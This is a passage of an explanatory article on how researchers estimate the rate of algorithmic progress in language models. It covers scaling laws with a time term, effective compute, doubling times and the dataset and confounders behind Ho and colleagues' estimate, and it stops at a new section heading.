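# Scaling laws with a time term: estimating how fast language-model algorithms improve

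## What does it mean for language-model algorithms to become more efficient?

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers train one by running a neural network over large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. Today's models predict text far better than those of 2012, partly because developers use more computing power and text, and partly because they have found better methods, such as new network designs and better rules for how large a network to train. Researchers call the contribution of better methods algorithmic progress.

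Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given quality of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some figures differ between the March 2024 preprint and the revised paper released that December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

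### Loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To test a model, researchers take text that was not in its training data and record the probability the model assigned, at each position, to the token that came next. The penalty at each position is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average penalty over the whole text is called the loss, or cross-entropy per token, and a lower loss means better predictions.

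Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Cutting the loss by 0.1 cuts perplexity by about 10 per cent, whatever the starting loss. Strictly, two perplexities are comparable only if both models split text into tokens the same way, because short fragments are easier to guess than whole words. Loss usually falls as a model gets better at useful tasks, but it doesn't have to.

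### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and N is the number of parameters. D is the number of tokens in the training data. The training compute C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, and N and D together determine it to a good approximation.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the arithmetic for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about 4N more. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the whole of training.

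The shortcut ignores some of the work, including part of the attention step, in which the transformer relates each token to earlier ones, but the omission makes little difference. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted the operations in detail for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the shortcut's estimate.

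### The Hoffmann scaling law

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. Hoffmann and colleagues, at the laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because even a perfect reader can't always be sure of the next word. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, D. The scaling exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow.

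The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters removes about 21 per cent of the parameter term, and doubling the data removes about 18 per cent of the data term. Each further doubling removes the same percentage of what remains, so returns diminish.

Two DeepMind models make a convenient example. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule both took between 5 and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Putting their sizes into the equation gives:

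| Model | Irreducible loss | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 6.9 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla used fewer parameters and more data, which lowered the loss with almost no extra compute, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A better rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data therefore counts as algorithmic progress, even though the network's design hardly changed.

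The constants need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, fitted the same equation again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped before reaching the best values. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term, by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to 1.97, close to the first answer, but the data term is only 0.08, half its former size. So a scaling law can predict losses quite well and still misjudge how much more data would reduce them, which matters when the law is used to measure efficiency.

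### Effective compute and doubling times

Ho and colleagues' preprint defines an algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Cheaper or faster chips don't count as algorithmic improvements, because compute is measured in operations rather than dollars or hours. The study also leaves out improvements developers make after the main phase of training, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Better training text is harder to exclude. If a cleaner dataset lets a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens, the method counts this as an efficiency gain, whether or not anybody improved an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

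Efficiency gains can be expressed as equivalent amounts of extra hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If this year's methods need one eighth of the compute that 2018 methods needed for the same performance, a training run of 10²² FLOP today has an effective compute of 8 × 10²² FLOP in 2018 terms.

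That figure refers to a hypothetical training run. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI paper, describes it as scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody runs this experiment at full size, but Hernandez and Brown used the idea to make a rough estimate. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency in their own measurements had risen 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

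The multiplication also assumes that one efficiency figure holds at every scale. On a chart of capability against compute, a new method would then shift the curve sideways. Epoch AI points out that a new method might instead change the curve's slope, so the gain would depend on how much compute the developer uses.

If effective compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the doubling time alone describes the trend. This is the time better algorithms take to double effective compute, or equivalently to halve the compute needed for a fixed loss. Some authors give doubling times in months and others give yearly multiples. For a doubling time of T months, the yearly multiple is 2^(12/T).

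| Doubling time | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 times | about 1,000,000 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | about 33,000 times |
| 12 months | 2.0 times | about 1,000 times |
| 16 months | 1.7 times | about 180 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 32 times |

The exact figure matters because, as the last column shows, the gains from doubling times of six and eight months differ by a factor of about 30 over a decade. Efficiency gains also multiply the effect of growth in hardware and spending. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

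### Measuring efficiency by retraining

Hernandez and Brown got their efficiency figures mainly by retraining image-recognition models. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. When they retrained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of images. They then trained later designs from scratch, mostly with public code and its recommended settings, and noted when each one matched that score. To calculate the compute each design used, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes needed. They got the training details for EfficientNet, the newest design, from its developers.

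The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a reported efficiency doubling time of 16 months. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's Law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Models differed in how they saved compute. GoogLeNet, an early successor, needed 11 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet, but each pass used over twice as much compute, so the net gain was only 4.3-fold. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes and half the compute per pass.

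The advantage of retraining is that researchers can fix a target and count the operations directly, without a theory of how accuracy depends on scale. The result still depends on their choices. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Changing how quickly the newer networks' learning rate fell during training often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The rate of improvement also varied by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown calculated that the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled about every six months.

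A deeper limit is that retraining only works when the old method can reach the target with a feasible amount of compute. AlexNet's accuracy met this condition by definition, since AlexNet had already reached it. To measure the full gain in language modelling in the same way, someone would have to train a network design from the early 2010s until it matched a recent large model, which might take an enormous amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown thought their approach understated progress for this reason, since the first system to do something new may already have needed far less compute than its predecessors would have. They suggested using scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for training runs too large to carry out.

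### Measuring efficiency from published results

Ho and colleagues took up that suggestion for language models. They fitted an equation to over 200 test results, mostly gathered from other people's papers. This takes much less compute than retraining models and covers more than a decade of research, but it limits the analysis to the models developers happened to build.

Those models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a web summary of the study, notes that models became larger and more proficient over the same years, so a chart of loss against date can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of efficiency. Tracking how compute fell over time among models with about the same performance is unreliable too, because few models qualify at any one level and the trend line has to be drawn through a handful of points. The newsletter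 essay mentions a case where this approach implied a 30,000-fold gain in a single year.

An equation helps with the shortage by estimating what a change of scale alone would have done. In an invented example, a developer in 2018 trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. If Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants describe the methods of that year, the model's loss is 2.58. In 2022 another developer uses newer methods to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data, which takes 100 times the compute, and gets a loss of 2.05. According to the equation, the 2018 methods would have reached 2.13 at that larger scale, so scale accounts for most of the improvement and better methods for only 0.08.

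The same equation converts that 0.08 into compute. To get from 2.13 to 2.05, the 2018 methods would need about twice the parameters and twice the data, which is four times the compute. The newer methods are therefore four times as efficient. Efficiency doubled twice in four years, so its doubling time is 24 months.

The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give the same loss of 2.13 for the 2018 methods at the larger size, but the compute those methods need to reach 2.05 rises from 4 times to 5.3 times, and the doubling time drops to 20 months. The corrected irreducible loss is higher, so a gain of 0.08 is a larger share of the loss that can still be removed, and the older methods need more compute to match it. The measured losses are identical in both calculations, so the estimated rate of progress changed only because the assumed relation between scale and loss did.

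Hoffmann and colleagues' equation also has no term for the date. They didn't need one because they trained their models at one laboratory with one set of methods. Ho and colleagues had to add time to the equation to estimate the rate of progress from models that other people had trained over a decade.

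## How does a time term in a scaling law become a doubling time?

A scaling law with a time term estimates the effects of a later publication date and of a bigger training run. The ratio of these two effects gives a doubling time.

### The image-classification model

Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this approach in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), and both later worked on the language-model study. According to a summary by Epoch AI, their dataset covered a hundred computer vision models with published results on ImageNet.

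They preferred an equation to Hernandez and Brown's method of tracking the compute needed to reach one target accuracy, because the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the target. By their estimates, the compute needed to label 60 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to match a recent record, so a difficult target makes nearly all progress look algorithmic.

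Their equation predicts a model's accuracy P, the share of photographs it labels correctly with its first guess:

P = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = α₁ + α_year·(Y − 2012) + α_compute·ln(compute)

d = β₁ + β_year·(Y − 2012) + β_data·ln(images)

Y is the year of publication, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantities c and d are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale. Because the equation multiplies σ(c) by σ(d), accuracy can't exceed σ(d) even with unlimited compute, or σ(c) even with unlimited images.

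The equation expresses compute and images as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The fitted constants α₁ = 0.889 and β₁ = 1.783 give an accuracy of 0.71 × 0.86 = 0.61, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 0.63. For a model with the same compute and images but 2022 methods, the equation gives an accuracy of 0.81.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a doubling time by comparing how much c rises with each year and with each doubling of compute. They estimated α_year at 0.159 and α_compute at 0.154. Each year therefore adds 0.159 to c, and each doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Dividing 0.107 by 0.159 gives 0.67 years, so better methods add as much to c in about 8.1 months as doubling compute does.

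The reported figure is a little longer because it comes from a bootstrap, a method that refits the equation to many random resamples of the data to see how much the estimates vary. The mean doubling time across resamples was 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. Averaging doubling times tends to give a longer result than averaging growth rates and then converting to a doubling time. For example, growth rates of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 a year average 1.0, which gives a doubling time of 8.3 months. The separate doubling times are 16.6, 8.3 and 5.5 months, which average 10.2 months.

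The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16-month estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu thought their central estimate was shorter partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards.

Their nine-month estimate covers only gains in compute efficiency. The estimate for data efficiency, β_year, was 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so they couldn't tell from the dataset whether methods had become better at learning from a given number of images. The coefficient on the number of images was also hard to estimate. Without restrictions, about 5 per cent of resamples gave it unrealistic values, so Erdil and Besiroglu added penalties that pulled the coefficients towards zero.

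When accuracy is high, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^(−x), and their equation simplifies to:

1 − P ≈ Ã/compute^α_compute + B̃/images^β_data

Here Ã and B̃ shrink exponentially with the date. The equation has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, except that it uses the error rate instead of the loss, has no irreducible term, and uses compute instead of parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu chose compute because it fitted their data better. The doubling time for compute can therefore be calculated directly from one pair of coefficients. The language-model equation has terms for parameters and data but none for compute, so calculating the doubling time from it takes an extra step.

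### Adding time to the language-model equation

Ho and colleagues start from Hoffmann and colleagues' law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and rename the exponents α_param and β_data. They then define effective parameters and effective data:

N_eff = N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here exp(x) means e^x. Y is the publication date, which can include fractions of a year, and Y₀ is a reference year in which the effective and actual amounts are equal. The constants α′ and β′ are growth rates. If α′ were 0.7, for example, effective parameters would double roughly every year, and a model with 1 billion parameters published two years after the reference year would have about 4 billion effective parameters.

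The next step is to put the effective amounts into the scaling law. For the parameter term this gives:

A/N_eff^α_param = (A/N^α_param)·exp(−α_param·α′·(Y − Y₀))

The exponent applies to the growth factor as well as to N, so the whole term shrinks at a rate of α_param × α′ a year. Ho and colleagues call this product α_year. The same substitution in the data term gives β_year = β_data × β′, and the complete augmented scaling law is:

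L = E + (A/N^α_param)·exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data)·exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Fitting this equation to published results yields α_year and β_year, the rates at which the two loss terms shrink when N and D stay the same. Division then recovers the growth rates of the effective inputs:

α′ = α_year/α_param and β′ = β_year/β_data

The division converts a lower loss into saved resources. In the NeurIPS estimates, better methods shrink the data term by 3.7 per cent a year, while doubling the data shrinks it by only 2.1 per cent. A year of progress is therefore equivalent to about 1.8 doublings of data. If the exponent were smaller, each doubling would shrink the term less, so the same yearly improvement would be equivalent to more doublings. Small errors in a small exponent can therefore change the result a lot.

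The choice of reference year doesn't affect the growth rates, because moving Y₀ by a year only multiplies A and B by constants, and neither appears in the formulas for α′ and β′. E doesn't appear in them either, but assuming a different irreducible loss could change the exponents that best fit the data.

### Combining parameters and data

Effective parameters double when exp(α′t) = 2, where t is the time in years. Solving for t gives the doubling time for parameters, T_N, and the same calculation gives the doubling time for data, T_D:

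T_N = ln 2/α′ = (α_param/α_year)·ln 2

T_D = ln 2/β′ = (β_data/β_year)·ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Multiplying two exponentials adds their growth rates, which means effective compute grows at a rate of α′ + β′. Its doubling time is:

T_C = ln 2/(α′ + β′) = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. In 24 months, effective parameters would double once and effective data twice, so effective compute would double three times.

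### The preprint and published estimates

Ho and colleagues' March 2024 preprint gives α_year = 0.004 and α_param = 0.068, so effective parameters grow at a rate of 0.004/0.068 = 0.059 a year and take almost 12 years to double. For data, β_year = 0.036 and β_data = 0.040, so effective data grows at a rate of 0.036/0.040 = 0.9 a year and doubles in 0.77 years, or 9.2 months. Effective compute grows at the sum of these rates, 0.959 a year, and doubles in ln 2/0.959 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

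The table repeats the calculation with the estimates in the NeurIPS paper, which the team produced after checking the dataset again and correcting errors.

| Quantity | March 2024 preprint | NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| α_param | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| β_year | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| β_data | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Growth rate of effective parameters, α′ | 0.059 | −0.012 |
| Growth rate of effective data, β′ | 0.900 | 1.267 |
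| Growth rate of effective compute, α′ + β′ | 0.959 | 1.255 |
| Doubling time from these values | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Bootstrap median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |

The doubling time fell from 8.7 to 6.6 months between the two versions mostly because the exponent β_data fell by a quarter, which made the same improvement in loss equivalent to much more data. The yearly rate β_year hardly changed.

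The published α_year is negative, which would mean that newer methods use parameters slightly less well than older ones, with effective parameters halving about every 58 years. But the 90 per cent interval for α_year runs from −0.032 to 0.017, so parameter efficiency could have risen or fallen. Across the bootstrap resamples, when one of the two time coefficients is high, the other tends to be low, and their combined effect varies less than either alone. In Epoch AI's newsletter essay, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, recalls that small changes to the fitting setup sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters, while the result for compute was much more stable. The study is therefore better evidence about the total gain in efficiency than about how that gain divides between parameters and data.

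The doubling times in the table differ slightly from the bootstrap medians. Rounding explains some of the gap, since the paper prints coefficients to three decimal places and β_data is only 0.030. Unrounded values consistent with the NeurIPS table could give anything from 6.4 to 6.9 months. That range excludes the bootstrap median of 6.1 months, so the order of the calculation must matter as well. The table's figure is calculated from one central value for each coefficient. For the bootstrap, Ho and colleagues calculated a doubling time from each resample's four coefficients, then took the median. Because the coefficients vary together and the formula divides one by another, that median needn't equal the doubling time calculated from the central values.

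The paper's headline figure of about eight months comes from pooling results across several versions of the equation, which gives a median of 7.5 months, rather than from either the 6.1-month or the 6.6-month figure.

### Matching a doubled compute budget

The formula for T_C multiplies effective parameters by effective data and doesn't account for how well a developer divides compute between them. Ho and colleagues therefore checked it with a numerical procedure that assumes the best possible division. The procedure also works for versions of the equation whose exponents change over time, where the simple formula doesn't apply.

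The procedure starts with a compute budget C and finds the N and D that give the lowest loss while satisfying 6ND = C. It then doubles the budget, finds the best N and D again and records the lower loss. It then returns to the original N and D and makes the publication date later until the equation predicts that lower loss. The doubling time is the time between the original and later dates.

In the preprint, this procedure gave a median of 8.6 months, while the formula gave 8.4. In the NeurIPS paper, both methods gave 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

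They agree because doubling the budget and waiting for a time T_C both double N_eff × D_eff, and this product determines the lowest achievable loss. The budget fixes N × D at C/6. On any given date, N_eff and D_eff are N and D multiplied by known growth factors, so the budget also fixes N_eff × D_eff, which equals effective compute divided by 6. The developer can trade effective parameters for effective data but can't change their product, so the lowest loss depends only on that product.

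Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the best division shows how that loss falls. If C_eff is effective compute, the best N_eff grows in proportion to C_eff^(β/(α+β)) and the best D_eff in proportion to C_eff^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into the scaling law makes the parameter and data terms shrink at the same rate:

L_min = E + M·C_eff^(−αβ/(α+β))

M is a constant that depends on A, B and the exponents. With the NeurIPS exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.022, so doubling effective compute removes about 1.5 per cent of the loss above E, whether the doubling comes from a larger budget or from better methods.

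The agreement is close but not exact because the numerical procedure re-optimizes N and D for the doubled budget but not for the later date. In the NeurIPS estimates, nearly all progress is in data efficiency, so a developer at the later date would do slightly better with more parameters and less data. With the coefficients in the table, keeping the old split between parameters and data lengthens the doubling time from 6.63 to 6.65 months. The difference is small because shifting a little compute between parameters and data barely changes the loss when the split is near the optimum.

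### Models with an unbalanced division

Many real models were far from the best division of compute between parameters and training data. GPT-3 and PaLM, large models from OpenAI and Google, trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. For such models, a doubling of effective compute no longer corresponds to a fixed improvement in loss.

Gopher, for example, had too many parameters for its data. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, doubling its effective data would lower its loss by 0.044, but doubling its effective parameters would lower it by only 0.011. In the formula, each is one doubling of effective compute. How much Gopher would gain from better methods therefore depends on whether they improve the use of data or of parameters. Ho and colleagues' data determine this part of the estimate least well.

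For an unbalanced model, the formula is still exact, but it covers only the compute saved while keeping N_eff and D_eff fixed. A later developer can do this by dividing N by the growth in parameter efficiency and D by the growth in data efficiency, which leaves the predicted loss unchanged. After 6.6 months, the NeurIPS estimates imply almost the same number of parameters and half the data, and so half the compute. The developer could save more by also correcting the split of compute between parameters and data, but the formula doesn't include that saving.

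For the same reason, the time coefficients don't capture Chinchilla's better division of compute between N and D. The equation already contains both, so that improvement shows up in their terms. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain separately, by comparing the division Kaplan and colleagues recommended with the one Hoffmann and colleagues found. In the NeurIPS paper, the newer rule cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and by 1.6 at the scale of PaLM. These factors are small compared with the total gain in efficiency over the decade, but T_C doesn't include them.

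### The assumptions about progress

The equation assumes that efficiency grows at the same percentage rate throughout the period. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate in their image study because their dataset was small and most of its models came from later years, so separate estimates for each year would have been too noisy. They warned readers not to take the result as evidence that progress had been steady. In language modelling, the transformer arrived in 2017 as one large change, but the basic equation spreads its benefits evenly over the whole period.

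The equation also uses only the date to account for the quality of an algorithm, so it assumes that everyone who publishes on the same date has equally good methods. A 2020 model with an old design gets the same efficiency factor as the most advanced model of that month. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that, read literally, this rules out one company having better algorithms than another in the same year. Ho has since called the assumption "clearly false" in the Epoch AI essay. The exponential can also be read as an average around which developers vary, but the estimates can still be wrong if developers with better methods also tend to choose larger or smaller training runs.

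Finally, the equation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because the equation's growth factors depend on the date but not on N or D. Any single figure for effective compute makes the same assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that contradict it for the transformer, whose advantage over an earlier network design grew with compute. If savings do depend on scale, a doubling time is well defined only for a stated amount of compute, and a rate estimated mostly from smaller models may not apply to the largest ones.

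## What data and fitting procedure lie behind the language-model estimate?

Ho and colleagues went through 226 papers and collected about 410 language models with a reported perplexity per token. Their dataset also includes 25 models that they tested themselves with a public evaluation program.

The results come from three benchmarks on which papers had reported perplexity for years. Each is a collection of text with one part for training and another for testing. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test text, but WikiText-103 has about 103 million words of training text and WikiText-2 has about 2 million. Penn Treebank is an older, smaller collection of newspaper text.

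### From 410 models to about 231

To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues needed each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count N and training data D. About 370 models had all four. When a paper didn't give N, they took it from the known model that had been copied, or calculated it from the layer sizes. For D, they counted the tokens in the training text once, however many times the model trained on them.

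They then left out models that used any of these techniques:

- retrieval, in which a model looks up passages in a separate store of text as it makes predictions
- compression or pruning, which shrinks a network, for example by deleting parameters
- neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs
- distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs
- caches, which raise the probability of words that have recently appeared in the test text

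Ho and colleagues expected the excluded models to scale differently from the rest. N and D also describe these models' inputs poorly. For example, a distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but 6ND for the smaller model doesn't include that compute. The exclusions make the equation more suitable for the remaining models, but they also remove some real inventions, so the doubling time omits any compute those techniques saved.

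The main analysis keeps at most three models per paper, because similar models from one paper provide less independent evidence than models from different papers. The paper on OPT, a family of models from Meta, originally supplied 14. The limit removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to an appendix. The total of 231 models is probably the count after this removal, since the paper later reports 103 transformers and 127 other models after filtering, but the main text could also be read as giving the count before it.

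Ho and colleagues selected the models in the dataset rather than sampling them at random. From papers with several models, they took those that were evaluated on different benchmarks, differed greatly in size, or used significantly different algorithms. If a paper had ten or more, they favoured the models with the lowest perplexity in each category. The dataset has few results from before 2017. Training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude, but about 80 per cent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Gopher and Chinchilla used over 5 × 10²³ FLOP, far above that range, so the fit depends mostly on much smaller models.

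### The fitted equation

The preferred model, specification 7, is the augmented scaling law in a form that is easier to fit:

L = exp[a − α_year(Y − Y₀) − α_param·ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β_data·ln(D/D₀)]

a = α_const + α_PTB·x_PTB + α_WT2·x_WT2

b = β_const + β_PTB·x_PTB + β_WT2·x_WT2

N₀ and D₀ are minimum values from the dataset. The x terms are dummy variables, which switch a constant on or off. x_PTB is 1 for Penn Treebank results and 0 otherwise, and x_WT2 is 1 for WikiText-2 results and 0 otherwise. Both are 0 for WikiText-103, so a = α_const and b = β_const.

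The first exponential is the parameter term from the earlier equation, with A = e^a × N₀^α_param, and the second is the data term. Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss E to zero because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data.

Writing the terms as exponentials keeps them positive whatever values the fitting program tries. Without division by N₀ and D₀, a small change in α_param would need a compensating change in a about 18 times as large for a model with 100 million parameters, because ln N is about 18. With the division, e^a + e^b is the predicted loss of a model with the minimum N and D in the reference year. The NeurIPS estimates of α_const and β_const are 0.903 and 0.791, which give a loss of 2.47 + 2.21 = 4.67 on WikiText-103, or a perplexity of about 107. On Penn Treebank, β_PTB adds 0.190 to b, which raises the predicted loss to 5.13 and the perplexity to about 170.

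The benchmarks need separate constants because some texts are harder to predict than others. Ho and colleagues use the same two scaling exponents and two yearly rates for every benchmark, so they assume that a year of progress shrinks each term by the same percentage on Wikipedia as on newspaper text. They can then estimate ten numbers from all the results together, instead of fitting three much smaller datasets separately.

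### What the fitting procedure minimises

The procedure looks for the coefficients that make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n)·Σ(Lᵢ − L̂ᵢ)² + δ·Σ|θⱼ|

Here n is the number of models, Lᵢ is the published loss of model i and L̂ᵢ is the loss the equation predicts for it. The first part is the mean squared error. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, predicting a perplexity 10 per cent too high adds the same amount to the error whether the published perplexity is 20 or 100. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. One miss of 0.4 in the loss adds as much as four misses of 0.2, so a few odd results can pull the fit towards them.

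The second part is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the penalised coefficients θⱼ. It helps keep the equation from fitting noise, and it tends to push to zero any coefficient that hardly improves the predictions. In the NeurIPS estimates, α_PTB and α_WT2 both round to 0.000, so the benchmarks differ only in their data terms. Ho and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 0.02 for δ, the strength of the penalty.

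The penalty can also move the doubling time in either direction, since shrinking β_data shortens it and shrinking β_year lengthens it.

### Are perplexities from 2012 and 2023 comparable?

Papers often leave out details of how they tested their models. Ho and colleagues selected results that seemed roughly comparable, but they couldn't always check that they were. On models left out of the fit, the equation typically misses the loss by about 0.22, or roughly 25 per cent in perplexity, but random errors of this kind partly cancel over 230 results. A trend would matter more, because if testing became steadily more favourable, the change would appear in the time coefficients as algorithmic progress.

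The main estimates imply that a year's improvement in methods cuts perplexity by around 10 per cent. Ho and colleagues argue that changes in testing are unlikely to produce so large a fall every year. This is a good argument against gradual drift in testing as the main explanation, but a single change in testing that many researchers adopted at about the same time could still lower perplexity as much as several years of better methods. The table converts the examples they give into years, counting each 10 per cent fall in perplexity as one year.

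| Change | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words | about 30 per cent lower | 3.4 years |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size | 32 per cent lower | 3.7 years |
| Undoing formatting left by WikiText's word-splitting | about 10 per cent lower | 1 year |
| Testing with a larger stride | about 10 per cent higher | −0.9 years |

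These are effects on particular models, so the average effect on the dataset could be much smaller.

### Tokenisation

Splitting text into smaller pieces can lower perplexity without improving the predictions. Suppose one model predicts whole words with a loss of 3.0 per word. A second model gives the same test text the same overall probability but splits it into 1.3 times as many tokens. Its total loss is the same, but the average per token is 2.31, so its perplexity is about 10 instead of 20.

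The 30 per cent reduction in the table comes from changing the vocabulary of an LSTM from words to word fragments while keeping its design the same. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network that was common before the transformer. Ho and colleagues expect the switch to fragments to appear in their data as a one-time drop around the first GPT models, which could exaggerate progress in that period.

They added a term γ·ln(vocabulary size) to the equation to test how vocabulary size affects the estimated doubling time. The logarithm is a natural choice because a model that assigns equal probability to each of V tokens has a loss of ln V. The median doubling time was 5.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.6 to 11.8 months, compared with 6.1 months for the preferred model. The new equation predicted omitted results about as well as the preferred model did. The same check in Ho and colleagues'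 preprint had lowered the median from 8.4 to 8.0 months.

The check is reassuring but not very demanding. Typical vocabularies have about 10,000 tokens on Penn Treebank, 22,000 on WikiText-2 and 268,000 on WikiText-103, but the benchmark constants already account for differences between benchmarks. Within each benchmark, most models have vocabularies of similar size, which limits how much tokenisation can distort the estimate but also leaves little variation from which to estimate γ.

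A better tokeniser can also save compute. Gundlach and colleagues took a published estimate of a 1.68-fold saving, equivalent to about six months of progress at an eight-month doubling time, but left it out of their historical total because they considered it too uncertain.

### Context length and stride

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can use at once. Longer contexts usually lower the loss because earlier text helps the model predict what comes next. Context lengths grew considerably over the period, but the equation has no term for them.

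Ho and colleagues roughly estimated how much the growth in context length mattered. They combined a published relation between context length and loss in Meta's Llama 2 models with data on how context lengths had grown. The resulting yearly fall in loss was 10 to 60 per cent as large as the fall they attributed to algorithms. A relation from Kaplan and colleagues produced a similar result.

If longer contexts accounted for 10 to 60 per cent of the measured yearly gain, and removing that contribution left the scaling exponents unchanged, the 6.1-month doubling time would become 6.8 to 15 months. Whether to remove it is debatable. Some of the growth in context length came from better algorithms, such as FlashAttention, which computes the attention step faster and made long contexts more practical. But giving an existing model more context during a test doesn't make its training more efficient.

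Stride affects how much context a model can use. When a test text is longer than the model's context window, evaluators move the window through the text, and the stride is how far it moves at each step. With a window of 1,000 tokens and a stride of 1,000, the first token in each window has no context. With a stride of 100, the model is scored only on the last 100 tokens of each full window, and each has at least 900 tokens before it. Smaller strides give lower perplexities but take more computation, so evaluators often chose larger strides for larger models. This would make recent models look slightly worse and progress look slower, the opposite of the likely bias from tokenisation.

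### Training on the benchmark's own text

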